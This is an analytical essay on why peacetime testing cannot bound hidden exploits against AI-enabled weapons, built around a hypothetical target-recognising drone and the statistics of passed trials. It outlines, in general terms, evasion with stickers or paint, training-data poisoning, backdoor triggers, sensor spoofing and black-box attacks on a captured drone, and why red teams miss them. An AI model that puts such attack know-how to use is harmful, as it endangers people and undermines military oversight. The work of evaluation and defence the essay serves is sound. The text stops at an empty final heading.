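# Why peacetime testing cannot bound an adversary's undisclosed exploits against military AI

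## What is tested, what is hidden, and what a bound would mean

Military test and evaluation collects evidence about how a weapon behaves to help decide whether to field it. Autonomous and AI-enabled weapons, in which software picks out objects, plans routes or chooses targets with little human help, go through this process too. Adversaries study the same weapons, and one of them may find an undisclosed exploit and keep it for a war. An undisclosed exploit is a working way to make a system fail that its owner does not know about and its holder has not used openly. The question is whether good results in peacetime tests can bound the danger from such exploits, which means setting a justified upper limit on the risk, stated with a confidence level and the assumptions it needs.

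Suppose an army buys a small autonomous drone that patrols a stretch of road, photographs each vehicle it passes and labels it as a tank, a truck, a bus or another type. It attacks any vehicle it labels a tank. The army accepts one wrong label in a hundred, and in testing the drone did better than that. Such a drone is plausible. In 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed Pentagon projects that included weapons for recognising targets and for defeating camouflage, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

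### Why a learned model fails in odd places

In conventional software, a programmer writes the decision rule. A hand-written vehicle recogniser might contain an instruction like "if it has tracks and a turret, call it a tank", and a reviewer could read that line, disagree with it, or trace a mistake back to it. The developers of the drone's recogniser instead gathered many photographs labelled with the right answer, then ran a procedure that gradually adjusted the numbers inside the model until its answers matched the labels. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for testing AI-enabled systems in realistic conditions, draws the same distinction between hand-coded logic and logic derived from patterns in training data.

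A model that recognises images may contain hundreds of millions of these adjustable numbers, or parameters. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that parameters generally have no simple meaning in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. Nobody can therefore open the drone's model and find the line about turrets. The guidebook concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Its reasons include this opacity and the fact that a small change in the input can change the output.

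Training partly explains that sensitivity, because a model can learn any regularity in the pictures that helps match the labels. A person would also use some of these, such as the outline of a gun barrel, but others are faint textures that a person would never notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives reliance on these "non-robust features" as a possible reason why adversarial examples exist. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to see, so that the model gives a wrong answer. The alteration can also be physical. Researchers have made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, though a driver would still recognize the signs. They have also printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition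 system mistake the wearer for someone else.

Fog makes the job harder for both the drone and a human observer, and it turns up in trials without anyone planning it. A stickered vehicle, by contrast, is easy for a human observer to recognize and will almost never turn up in a trial unless somebody who already suspects the problem puts it there.

### The ways in

Attacks like the stickers are called evasion, or deceptive inputs. The adversary changes the scene in front of the camera without altering the model. On the drone's road, the model might then label a tank "bus" or an ambulance "tank". These attacks need not be sophisticated. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The people behind those pages had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images,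 and had not used the optimisation methods common in the research literature.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training. An adversary who can slip pictures or false labels into the training data changes what the model learns. Ordinary performance checks will usually catch a general loss of accuracy, but they probably won't catch wrong answers on a few chosen targets. The adversary may not need to break into a computer, because an army that photographs enemy vehicles to train its drone is collecting scenes that the enemy partly arranged. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, lists camouflage, concealment and deception as ways to poison training data.

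A backdoor is behavior that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when a secret trigger is present. A drone with a backdoor could label every vehicle on the test range correctly but label a tank as a bus whenever the tank carried a particular mark. The National Academies call testing against all possible triggers "intractable". They recommend making backdoors difficult to plant and, where an attack would degrade overall performance, monitoring the system while it runs.

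False sensor signals can defeat the drone without affecting its vehicle recogniser. If a transmitter imitates navigation satellite signals, the drone may miscalculate its position and patrol the wrong road while still labelling everything on it correctly.

Ordinary software flaws may well matter more than any of these. The drone has a radio, an operating system and a ground station, and a flaw in one of them could let an intruder switch the drone off or steer it away. The National Academies judged that such traditional threats frequently dominate the new ones that come with AI. Repairing one flaw also doesn't rule out others. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had AI models attack and repair software in five nonpublic environments. After a defender had stopped the initial exploit, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about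 18%. The intervals were not independent and the software was not military, so the figure illustrates the problem but shouldn't be used as an estimate for the drone.

How much of this an adversary can do depends on their access to the model. White-box attacks use knowledge of a model's internal workings, while black-box attacks use only its inputs and outputs. The National Academies found that existing research mostly considers attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, and that such attacks are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with their usual protections. This is a serious objection to applying academic results directly to weapons. But the same chapter notes that an attack built on a more accessible model may also work on the protected one, and that manipulating the scene requires no access to the model. Recent black-box attacks also need few queries, typically fewer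 than 1,000, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An adversary who captured one working drone and could read the labels its model outputs could probably make that many.

### The kinds of test

Developmental testing checks whether a system and its parts meet their technical specifications. For the drone, this includes battery life, radio range and how accurately the model labels new photographs. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers are to withhold an independent set of test data from the developers, which guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples.

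Operational testing means testing a complete system with ordinary users in conditions meant to resemble its use in war. For example, soldiers rather than the manufacturer's engineers would fly a drone over a range with real vehicles, smoke and bad weather, and evaluators would judge whether the soldiers could carry out the mission. Traditionally, a system that fails goes back to developmental testing and one that passes is cleared for use, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023).

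Threat-representative testing tries the system against equipment, signals or tactics modeled on what intelligence analysts believe an adversary has. Testers might set out copies of a decoy tank that analysts have seen in satellite pictures, or run a jammer built to the specifications of a foreign one.

In adversary emulation, testers reproduce the known methods of a particular adversary. If a foreign hacking unit usually breaks into networks in a certain way, the testers try the same method on the drone's ground station.

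A red team is a group of people or programs assigned to attack a system on its owner's behalf, using any methods they can invent. It is the closest that testing comes to an adaptive attacker, who studies a particular system and its defences and designs an attack to fit them. Testers can then add the red team's discoveries to the regular tests.

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls for sufficient confidence that these weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days.

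### Three failure rates

A reader of the drone's test report could easily take its headline figure for an answer to three different questions.

The average failure rate is how often the drone mislabels a vehicle across the test distribution, meaning the situations testers draw their trials from and how often each one appears. The known-threat failure rate is how often the drone fails against a specific attack that the testers know about and have reproduced. The hidden-exploit failure rate is how often the drone would fail if the adversary used the best attack it has found and kept secret.

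A little algebra shows how far apart these can be. Say that a fraction $w$ of the vehicles carry whatever a certain exploit requires. The drone fails on those vehicles at rate $q$ and on all others at rate $p$. Its overall failure rate is then

$$(1-w)\,p + w\,q.$$

Let $p$ be 0.5% and $q$ be 90%. On the test range, the right pattern might appear by accident on one vehicle in a million, so the exploit adds about 0.00009 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The test report accurately lists a rate of 0.5%, which is within the army's limit of 1%. In wartime, the enemy puts the pattern on half of its vehicles, and the overall failure rate rises to about 45%. The model, $p$ and $q$ are all unchanged, but the rate has risen because the adversary chooses $w$ in war.

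Worst-case performance is a related but different idea. Vassilev and colleagues treat accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance, and they describe a trade-off in which improving one often reduces the other. An adversary only needs to find an input that is bad enough, not the worst one that exists. So a limit on how badly the drone can perform would also cover every hidden exploit of the kind it addresses. Trials alone can't establish that limit, because they sample situations and may miss the worst one.

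Known threats are an intermediate case. Testers can run a reproduced attack as many times as their resources allow and measure how often it works. The measured rate holds for the attack as they built it, but may not hold for the adversary's version if the intelligence was wrong or the adversary has since changed the method. It is also weak evidence about attacks that work on other principles. The National Academies found that defences designed around known attacks are not effective against novel ones.

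More trials do not fix this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets out three conditions for inferring behaviour in use from behaviour under test. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent the inputs in use, and success must generalise beyond the particular items tested. Extra test flights increase the sample size but do nothing about an enemy who picks inputs because they are absent from the test. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that test evidence for military AI agents supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as the article tested, the conditions, the sampled points and the measures match operational reality. That match is imperfect even without an enemy. The National Academies consider it certain that fielded models will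 meet conditions absent from their training data.

### The thesis

Tests can bound the average failure rate on the test distribution. They can partly bound the known-threat failure rate for each attack, depending on how faithfully testers reproduce it. They cannot bound the hidden-exploit failure rate without assumptions from outside the tests.

The last of these claims is the contentious one, and the difficulty lies in the assumptions a bound needs. A bound on the average error rate might state that, with 95% confidence, the drone mislabels fewer than one vehicle in a hundred, assuming independent trials and the same mix of vehicles, weather and behaviour in use as on the range. The army can check much of that. A bound on hidden exploits would need an assumption about what the adversary has looked for and failed to find, which the army cannot observe on its own range. Imagine two worlds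 with the same drone, one where the adversary holds an exploit against it and one where the adversary has never looked. As long as nobody uses the exploit, every test flight goes the same way in both worlds, so the test reports are identical. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves a general result of this type, that a finite assessment cannot rule out an adversary who stays dormant until certification and acts afterwards.

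Other sources can sometimes supply the missing assumptions. A mathematical proof might cover every input of a certain kind, a physical barrier might remove a route of attack, or continued monitoring after the drone enters service might limit how long an exploit keeps working. Each would need its own evidence, and the resulting bound would hold only for what that evidence covers.

Peacetime tests still provide useful evidence, even though they cannot bound an adversary's undisclosed exploits. Kaur rejects the view that safety tests are nearly worthless, arguing that a clean result limits the rate of a stated kind of failure and that, where such failures would have been common, their absence is strong evidence. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attacking one's own system can also close off many lines of attack and raise the effort required for the rest beyond what some attackers can manage.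 If a capable red team has spent months on the drone and the engineers have repaired what it found, the army has good reason to think the drone is harder to defeat than before, but it still has no upper limit on the rate of failure from hidden exploits. The lack of a bound does not show that an exploit exists, since the adversary may have found nothing or never searched.

An army could reasonably field the drone on these terms. Richard and colleagues distinguish the decision to field a system from testing, which produces data, and evaluation, which judges the data against criteria. The decision to field also weighs operational need, cost and schedule. The officer who makes it can accept a risk that nobody has bounded, but should know that the 0.5% in the test report does not include that risk.

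## What a run of passed trials can bound

Suppose the army's testers send 300 vehicles past the drone and it labels every one correctly. Its failure rate could still be above zero, since a drone that fails on one vehicle in a thousand would usually get through 300 without a mistake. To find an upper limit, assume that the trials are independent and that the drone fails each one with the same probability $p$. The chance of $n$ passes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

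$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 passes the limit is 0.99%, just below the army's accepted error rate of one wrong label in a hundred.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean run. It does not mean that this drone has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on what the army had reason to believe before the test.

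The same formula gives the risk of false certification, which means passing a system whose true failure rate is above the accepted limit. Kaur calculates that to keep this risk below 5%, testers need 299 clean trials if the true rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1% and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. A drone with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets a 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of passing 300 trials in a row. If testers allow one failure, they need roughly 475 trials to support the same limit.

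### When the trials resemble one another

An army probably won't have 300 different vehicles to spare. Say it has 12 and drives each past the drone 25 times. If the drone recognises a certain truck on the first pass it will probably recognise it on the second, so the later passes add less than the count suggests. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of trials in each group of similar trials and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With $m = 25$ and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 300 passes are then worth about 88, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 3.4%. If every pass by the same vehicle had the same outcome, the 300 would be worth 12 and the limit would be about 22%.

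Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula gives only a first approximation. However, positive correlation always makes a lucky clean run more likely.

Successive trials can also be correlated. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this with a second unknown, the probability that a run fails given that the previous run failed. Choosing a sensible unit for a trial also helps. A drone's camera might take hundreds of frames of one truck, and counting each frame as a trial would make the test look much larger than it is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by a vehicle's safety monitor as one trial, however many sensor readings went into it, but still describe independence as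 approximate at best.

They also found that records that list results only as "correct" or "wrong" can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. For the drone, calling a tank a bus and calling an ambulance a tank each count as one wrong label, but the second could kill patients. If the log doesn't separate them, the army has to guess how many of the drone's errors were of each kind.

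### How much a clean result should change the army's mind

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be from an unsafe system with how probable it would be from an acceptable one. Let $q_1$ be the probability that one trial makes an unsafe system fail, and $q_0$ the probability that the same trial makes an acceptable system fail. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, the ratio is

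$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

The new odds that the system is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. If an unsafe drone fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%, then 300 clean trials give a ratio of 0.22. An army that started at even odds should put the probability that the drone is unsafe at about 18%. If the failure rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 300 trials give a ratio of 0.86, which is hardly any evidence that the drone is acceptable.

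Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds under a fixed testing budget. With 100,000 independent trials and an acceptable failure rate half the unsafe one, even a perfect score cannot halve the odds that a system is unsafe if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. When failures are common, however, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, carrying 1.4 times as much evidence in 520 trials with an unsafe rate of 1%.

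The formula also applies to red teams, but each trial is a whole search. If a red-team member tries a hundred paint patterns on a vehicle, choosing each based on how the drone handled the last, that counts as one trial. All hundred probes depend on where that person started, so a bad first idea can undermine all of them. A second trial would need another operator, or at least a fresh start that shares nothing with the first.

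A single red-team campaign that finds nothing can still provide substantial evidence. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks unsafe systems 90% of the time ($q_1$) and acceptable ones 10% of the time ($q_0$). If it finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Testers using a fixed list of inputs would need about 4,400 clean trials to match that if the unsafe failure rate were 0.1%. If the campaign instead broke acceptable systems 85% of the time, five campaigns that found nothing would provide less evidence than the single one above. A high success rate for the red team is therefore poor evidence of a good test unless $q_0$ is also known. These percentages are invented for illustration, and real values would have to be measured. Measuring $q_1$ means running the campaign on a positive control, a system known to contain a flaw.

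### In war the enemy chooses the conditions

These calculations all concern failures under the test distribution, $Q$, rather than under the mix of situations in war, $P$. A run of passed trials limits the failure rate under $Q$ but, as Kaur points out, sets no limit under $P$, because situations in which the drone always fails can be arbitrarily rare in $Q$ and still make up nearly all of $P$.

Suppose that testing would meet a certain trigger once in a billion trials. The chance that it appears at least once in 3,000 trials is

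$$1 - (1 - 10^{-9})^{3000} \approx 0.000003.$$

The testers will almost certainly miss the trigger. Their 3,000 passes support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate under $Q$, and that limit is correct, since the trigger adds only a billionth to that rate. The enemy then paints the trigger on every tank, and the drone fails every time. The testers would need about three billion trials for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger by accident, which would take about 5,700 years at one trial a minute, day and night.

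A limit on wartime failures therefore needs an assumption that links $P$ to $Q$. One candidate is that no situation is more than $k$ times as common in war as in testing. The failure rate under $P$ is then at most $k$ times the rate under $Q$. With $k = 10$, the 3,000 passes would limit the wartime failure rate to 1%. An army could use weather records to defend a value like that for fog. For the painted trigger, $k$ is a billion, and the adversary sets it by choosing how often to use the trigger.

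Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves a general version. Take a safe system and an unsafe one that behave identically except on a set of trigger inputs. The triggers have probability $\varepsilon$ in testing and at least $\delta$ in use, and $L$ is the extra loss they cause on a scale from 0 to 1. Any estimate of the risk in use, made from $m$ random test trials, will for at least one of the two systems have an average error of at least

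$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

If the enemy always presents the trigger and it always works, then $\delta$ and $L$ are both 1. With the example's trigger and 3,000 trials, the error is at least 25 percentage points. The proof relies on the two systems producing the same test record unless a trial happens to include the trigger.

Srivastava also considers testers who choose each trial after seeing the earlier results. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the construction scatters the triggers among the possible inputs as if at random. Each new query then has the same small chance of hitting one, whatever the testers have learned. The result is limited, though, because the error it guarantees shrinks along with $\varepsilon$. To build triggers that an attacker can produce at will but testers cannot find, Srivastava has to give the attacker a cryptographic key that the testers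 lack. This describes a carefully planted backdoor fairly well, but not an accidental weakness, such as a recogniser that relies too heavily on one texture. Nobody scattered that weakness to hide it, so a skilled tester might home in on it.

If a probe can detect a trigger from the model's internal activity, the number of samples needed depends on the probe's accuracy instead of how rare the trigger is in testing. But Srivastava's estimate still requires samples from actual use, and before a war the army has no samples of what the enemy will do.

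### Older limits on testing for reliability

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before they put learned models in weapons. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. Repairing faults as they appear doesn't make the method practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the faults already removed from one program and estimated that the last of the 23 that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years to appear.

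Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached much the same conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and sees it run for $t_0$ hours without failure, they should give it a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of running another $t$ hours without failure. After 100 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore give the drone a 1 in 2 chance of completing the next 100 hours without one, but only a 1 in 11 chance for the next 1,000.

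The results in both papers hold only if conditions stay the same. Butler and Finelli assume that the probability of failure per input is constant and that tests run under actual operating conditions. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases that are statistically representative of use, and they add that nobody could yet use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another.

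Computers have since made it practical to run many more trials, and simulating three billion vehicles might now be feasible. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that they had ever set a fixed numerical ceiling, and they agree that large-scale simulation has moved the limit. The doubt is now whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers are trustworthy. A simulator for the drone would have to reproduce how a particular paint looks to a particular camera, and somebody would have to think of including that paint.

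Evidence from outside the trials can also reduce the number needed. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use it without claiming to know too much. An assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below the design target", and the method then picks, from all the detailed beliefs consistent with that statement, the one that gives the least favourable answer. Let $\theta$ be the confidence that the failure rate is at or below a target $\epsilon$, and let $p$ be the looser limit that the army wants to claim. After $n$ clean trials, the formula that Zhao and colleagues prove guarantees a confidence of at least

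$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Suppose the drone's designers aimed for a failure rate of 0.1% and the army wants 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%. If the army starts out 90% confident that the designers succeeded, it needs 83 clean trials. If it starts out only 10% confident, it needs 569, compared with 299 under the standard calculation. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for self-driving cars. Showing that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers would take 69 million fatality-free miles with a strong prior belief and 476 million with a weak one, compared with 275 million under the standard calculation.

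These savings hold only for an unchanged system in unchanged conditions. Salako and Muhammad restrict each claim to a narrow set of operating conditions, such as dry daytime driving in a city, at a signalled junction, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software. A different speed band counts as a different set of conditions.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a car tested in City A that moves to City B. The assessor then also needs a confidence $\phi$ that the car is no more dangerous in B than in A. If $\phi$ is 1, the miles driven in A count in full. At 0.99, a company with 69 million clean miles in A needs about 19 million more in B, and at 0.8 it needs about 170 million. If $\phi$ is no greater than $1-\theta$, the guaranteed confidence is zero however many miles the car has driven.

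Now let A be the test range and B the war. Because the army has no trials in B, the formula never guarantees a confidence above $(\phi+\theta-1)/\theta$. With $\theta$ at 90%, the army could reach 95% confidence only if it was already at least 95.5% sure, before any testing, that the drone would do no worse in war than on the range. The army has good reason not to be that sure, because the enemy is looking for conditions in which the drone fails. The bound then depends almost entirely on the army's belief about the enemy, and little on the test flights.

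Deliberate attack also changes what the statistics must measure. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) explains that reliability work tracks a system's failures over time in its usage environment, while in security work attackers replace that environment and their effort replaces time. Effort includes money, skill and hours spent studying the system offline or practising on a different one. A system that nobody attacks may run for years without a breach, so 10,000 hours on the range without an attack are no evidence of how well it would resist one. The paper proposes measures such as the average effort needed for the next breach, though it calls the approach tentative. If an enemy worked in secret, the army would see neither how much effort it spent nor whether it succeeded.

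### Choosing hard cases

Testers do not have to draw their trials at random. A red team can search for flaws deliberately, which routine operation does not do. Salako and Muhammad mention importance sampling, in which engineers test rare and dangerous traffic scenarios far more often than they occur and then weight the results to correct for it. If testers suspect a certain trigger, they can paint it on ten vehicles and learn in an afternoon what might otherwise take three billion random trials. In Kaur's terms, the probability that a trial exposes the flaw rises from a billionth to nearly one, while a sound drone passes as easily as before. Targeted testing is the best answer to the argument from $Q$ and $P$, and it is why an army should prefer a month of skilled attack to another 10,000 routine flights.

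A run of passed trials can bound the failure rate for the cases that testers think of. Suppose they suspect checkerboard patterns and the drone passes 300 trials with randomly chosen checkerboards. They can then claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails on fewer than 1% of checkerboards chosen in that way. The claim does not extend to stripes. It doesn't fully cover checkerboards either, because the enemy can search for the one in a thousand that fools the drone and paint it on every tank. Importance sampling has a related weakness, because its weighting step requires engineers to know how often each scenario will occur in use.

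Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a red team's attack success rate against an AI model estimates a quantity that someone must first define. The definition has to state what counts as success, what the attacker's goals are, and what resources and information the attacker can use. They also distinguish attacks built on the target system from attacks built on another system and carried over. If a red team tests this year's drone with patterns it designed against last year's, and the drone resists them, the army learns that the old patterns carry over badly, but not how the new drone would fare against patterns designed for it.

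Repeating a red-team campaign does not help find exploits of a kind that every team misses. Suppose that half of the exploits an enemy might plausibly hold are of a kind that a red team finds 90% of the time. The other half work on a principle that no red team has considered, so a campaign against them reports a failure only 10% of the time, the same rate as for a drone with no exploit. One campaign that finds nothing reduces the odds of an exploit to 56% of what they were. Ten such campaigns reduce them to 50% of the original odds, and a thousand reduce them no further, because every team has missed the same half. A positive control would not reveal the problem, since people can plant only the kinds of flaw they know about.

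The size of that blind half in practice has to be measured, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Kaur considers how well adaptive search finds rare failures the most important open question about these limits. If it finds them much faster than chance, testers could expose many weaknesses that random trials would miss, but the enemy could use the same methods on a captured drone.

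## Why a small hidden search finds what a large test effort misses

A red team has to find every serious flaw in a drone, while an enemy who captures the drone needs to find only one that the red team missed. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson used a simple model to show how much this difference matters.

The model assumes that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to steal a list of informers from the British Army's computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to keep him out, has 10 million hours of testing a year. After one year, Anderson writes, Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, yet there is only a 10% chance that Brian has found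 Paddy's.

The figures for Brian don't follow from the inputs. With a million bugs, testers find a new one about every 1,000 hours, so 10 million hours should produce about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total. Finding 100,000 would take about 100 million hours. Correcting the error strengthens Anderson's conclusion. The inputs give Brian only about a 10% chance of finding Paddy's bug within ten years, whereas Anderson expects Brian to find it by then. Brian's first 10 million hours reduce the chance that Paddy holds a bug unknown to Brian from 63.2% to 62.8%.

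Most bugs don't let an attacker in. If 1% do, Paddy, the attacker, needs about 100 volunteers to find one such bug a year. Anderson thinks it more realistic that Paddy would swap information with other subversive groups. Their combined effort would still be a hundredth of that of Brian, the defender.

### The enemy's expected stock

Anderson's argument works for other numbers too. Let a system have $N$ flaws, and let a searcher find each one at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour. After $D$ hours, the testers have missed a given flaw with probability $e^{-\lambda D}$. After $A$ hours, the enemy has found it with probability $1-e^{-\lambda A}$. If the two searches are independent and the testers fix everything they find, the expected number of unfixed flaws in the enemy's hands is

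$$S = N\,e^{-\lambda D}\left(1-e^{-\lambda A}\right).$$

The chance that the enemy holds at least one is very close to $1-e^{-S}$.

Suppose the drone has 1,000 flaws and $\lambda$ is one in a million. The army's testers search for a million hours, about a year's work for 500 people. The enemy searches for 10,000 hours, about a year's work for five. The testers find and fix about 632 flaws. The enemy finds about ten, and on average the testers have missed 3.7 of those, so the enemy has a 97% chance of holding at least one that works. To reduce that chance to 5%, the testers would need about 5.3 million hours, or 530 for each hour the enemy spends. By then they would have fixed all but about five flaws.

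The table shows how the result changes when the enemy always searches for 10,000 hours.

| Flaws ($N$) | Rate per hour ($\lambda$) | Testing hours ($D$) | Expected stock ($S$) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0 | 9.95 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 million | 3.7 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 5.3 million | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 in a million | 1 million | 0.04 | under 4% |
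| 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 9.9 | over 99.9% |

The enemy's advantage therefore depends on the system having many flaws. If it has only ten, a million hours of testing keeps the enemy's chance of success below 4%, even though the testers miss three or four of them.

Engineers can at least count flaws in the drone's ordinary software, such as a missing check on a radio message. Flaws in the recogniser are harder to count. Thousands of paint patterns might exploit the same weak texture, and retraining might remove some weaknesses while adding others, so $N$ is at best a rough idea for a learned model.

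### What the test log can reveal

Testing does not directly reveal $N$ or $\lambda$. If testers find ten flaws in their first 10,000 hours, the drone could have 1,000 flaws and a $\lambda$ of one in a million, or 100,000 flaws and a $\lambda$ of one in 100 million. Reducing the enemy's chance to 5% would take 5.3 million hours in the first case and 527 million in the second.

The log becomes more useful as testing goes on, because it shows how often the testers are still finding new flaws. Call that rate $r$. Each remaining flaw adds $\lambda$ to $r$ and adds at most $\lambda A$ to the enemy's expected stock, so

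$$S \le rA.$$

This holds even if some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose the testers complete a planned 600,000 hours without finding anything new. The reasoning behind the $3/n$ rule for passed trials then gives them 95% confidence that $r$ is below 5 per million hours. At that rate, an enemy who searches for 10,000 hours has an expected stock of at most 0.05 unfixed flaws, so the chance that it holds one is about 5% or less.

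That bound on undisclosed exploits holds even if the army doesn't know how many flaws the drone has. But it assumes that the enemy searches for no more than 10,000 hours and finds each flaw no faster than the testers would. If the enemy has a method that finds some flaws 100 times as fast, the limit on $S$ rises to 5, which is no reassurance. The army can't check either assumption by testing on its own range. Stolen designs, for instance, could speed up the enemy's search without changing anything in the test log.

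### How often a second searcher finds the same flaw

Records from civilian software give some idea of the rediscovery rate, which is how often a second searcher independently finds a flaw that a first searcher already holds. If the rate is high, testers will probably find much of what an enemy has, but if it is low, the enemy's stock of flaws can survive years of testing.

In the 2017 RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon examined a private collection of 207 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker does not know about. The collection covered 2002 to 2016 and belonged to a group RAND calls BUSBY. Many of the group's members had worked for states, and the group had supplied states with exploits, according to Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows*. The collection is about as close as public evidence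 comes to an enemy's secret stock.

The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before they became public. A quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Ablon found no characteristic, such as the type of flaw or the maker of the software, that clearly predicted a long or short life. The group wrote over 70% of the exploits in a month or less.

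Outsiders found and published 5.7% of the stock in a typical year. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years, so a rediscovery rate needs a time period to be meaningful. The yearly rate also looks low given the flaws' average lifetime of 6.9 years. If flaws became public at a steady rate, that lifetime would imply about 13% a year. Part of the gap probably comes from Ablon's method, which takes the median over periods when the group was still adding flaws, so outsiders had less than a full year to find many of them. At these yearly rates, roughly half to three-quarters of a stock would still be secret after five years.

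Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown of Exodus Intelligence, an exploit seller, reported seeing much shorter lifetimes, with an average closer to one year and a maximum of three.

The other large dataset covers flaws reported to software makers. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the OpenSSL encryption library. Two or more parties had independently reported 340 of them, or 12.7%. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The paper's first version had higher figures for the two browsers, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's own automated testing had generated.

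These rates could be too low or too high as a guide to what an enemy holds. Herr and colleagues can count a second report only if it arrives before a fix becomes public, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already fixed. Criminals and spies don't report their finds at all. Both problems lower the count. But somebody found and reported every flaw in the sample, so easy ones are probably overrepresented, and an enemy's best exploits may be harder to find.

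The paper also mentions a leak of tools from the US National Security Agency. Other people had already found and patched one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak. Herr and colleagues are sceptical of the resulting 20% rate, since nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock leaked.

None of this measures how often two secret holders find the same flaw. Ablon compares a private collection with public discoveries and says that comparing several private collections would be ideal. The results support Anderson's claim that different testers find different bugs, but they don't show why. Ablon suggests that long lives and low rediscovery could mean that flaws are either dense or hard to find. In the formula, that is a large $N$ or a small $\lambda$, and the army's test log has the same ambiguity.

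The formula also assumes that $\lambda$ stays constant, but the Heartbleed flaw suggests that it doesn't. The flaw was in OpenSSL for a little over two years before two groups independently found it within days of each other, which would be a remarkable coincidence at a constant rate. New tools or a shift in attention probably made the flaw easier to find. If so, the earlier years without a discovery were a poor basis for predicting how long it would stay hidden.

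### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

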